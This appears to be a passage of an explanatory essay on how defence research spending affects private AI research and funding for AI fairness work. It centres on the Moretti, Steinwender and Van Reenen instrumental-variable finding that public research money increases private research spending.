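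Research on fairness in AI has always been a small part of the total. In 2019 the NSF and Amazon promised it up to $20 million over three years, less than the limit on any one of the 25 larger defence contracts in the 2024 study. In April 2025 the NSF began cancelling grants that no longer matched its priorities, including many on diversity and misinformation. The administration's opposition to such research explains those losses better than defence spending does.

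Private donors have moved partly in the other direction. Sears says the MacArthur Foundation supports a growing group of organisations that work on AI and national security, including the Brennan Center, which studies oversight of AI in domestic security. Some of that money might otherwise have gone to other rights work, but these grants show that the security agenda can also bring funding to its critics.

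### When defence research brings in private money

Economists usually use "crowding out" more narrowly, to mean that public research money replaces research companies would have paid for anyway. Using data on industries in the rich countries of the OECD and on individual French companies, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) found in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* that public money instead increases companies' own research spending.

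A simple comparison of public and private research spending would not show whether one causes the other. Governments may support industries that are already growing, so public money would seem to produce research that would have happened anyway. They may also support struggling industries, which would make the money look ineffective. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen therefore used changes in defence funding that had little to do with an industry's prospects.

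Wars and foreign threats largely determine how much a country spends on defence research. After the attacks of September 2001, for example, the American defence research budget rose sharply, which affected some industries far more than others. Suppose aerospace normally receives 40% of a country's defence research money and food processing receives 1%. If a war raises the total by $10 billion, we would predict an extra $4 billion for aerospace and $100 million for food processing, whatever the prospects of either industry. If companies' own research then grows faster in aerospace, the defence money is a likely cause. Economists call a prediction used in this way an instrumental variable.

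Moretti and colleagues estimate that a 10% increase in government-funded research led, on average, to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded research. ITIF (2019), a Washington think tank, gave 4.3% in its summary of an early version of the paper. If a government spends $10 billion on research in an industry and companies spend $20 billion, the 5% to 6% estimate implies that an extra $1 billion of public money would bring in between $1 billion and $1.2 billion of private money. If companies spent only $5 billion, it would bring in at most $300 million.

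The method assumes that wars affect private research mainly through public research funding. But wars also bring orders for aircraft, and companies may do more research because they expect to sell more, in which case the orders would explain some of the effect. Still, the method is much stronger than comparing totals, and the finding makes it hard to argue that defence research generally reduces private research.

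Defence research does not necessarily help with civilian concerns about AI. Companies spend their own money where they expect a profit. A firm that receives defence funding to recognise vehicles in drone video might invest in better cameras and chips, some of which could later improve hospital scanners. But this gives it no reason to check whether hiring software treats older applicants fairly. Companies do such checks mainly when a law, a customer or bad publicity makes them, so total spending on AI research could grow by billions while research on fairness stayed the same.

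One exception is the research DARPA funded from 2017 on AI systems that could explain their decisions, which soldiers would need in order to know when to trust them. A borrower refused a loan by software could use the same kind of explanation. Moretti and colleagues measured the amount of research and its effect on productivity, so their results cannot show how often defence research also meets a civilian need.

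They also did not examine whether a government took the defence money from its own civilian research. More spending does not always buy proportionally more research. The economist Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that American research spending, much of it for defence, raised the pay of scientists and engineers. Part of any increase therefore goes to higher pay for the same people, and a university that studies algorithmic bias has to match the new salaries or lose staff.

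At present, commercial AI is probably a much bigger cause of that problem than defence. Denford and colleagues cite a forecast of $2.52 trillion in worldwide AI spending in 2026. The $7.2 billion in federal commitments, spread over about two and a half years, is about 0.3% of that. A researcher who leaves a university's fairness group is more likely to go to a company that sells chatbots than to the Pentagon. To measure what defence adds, economists could follow the careers of researchers who worked on bias and privacy, and see whether more of them left the subject when defence funding in their field rose.
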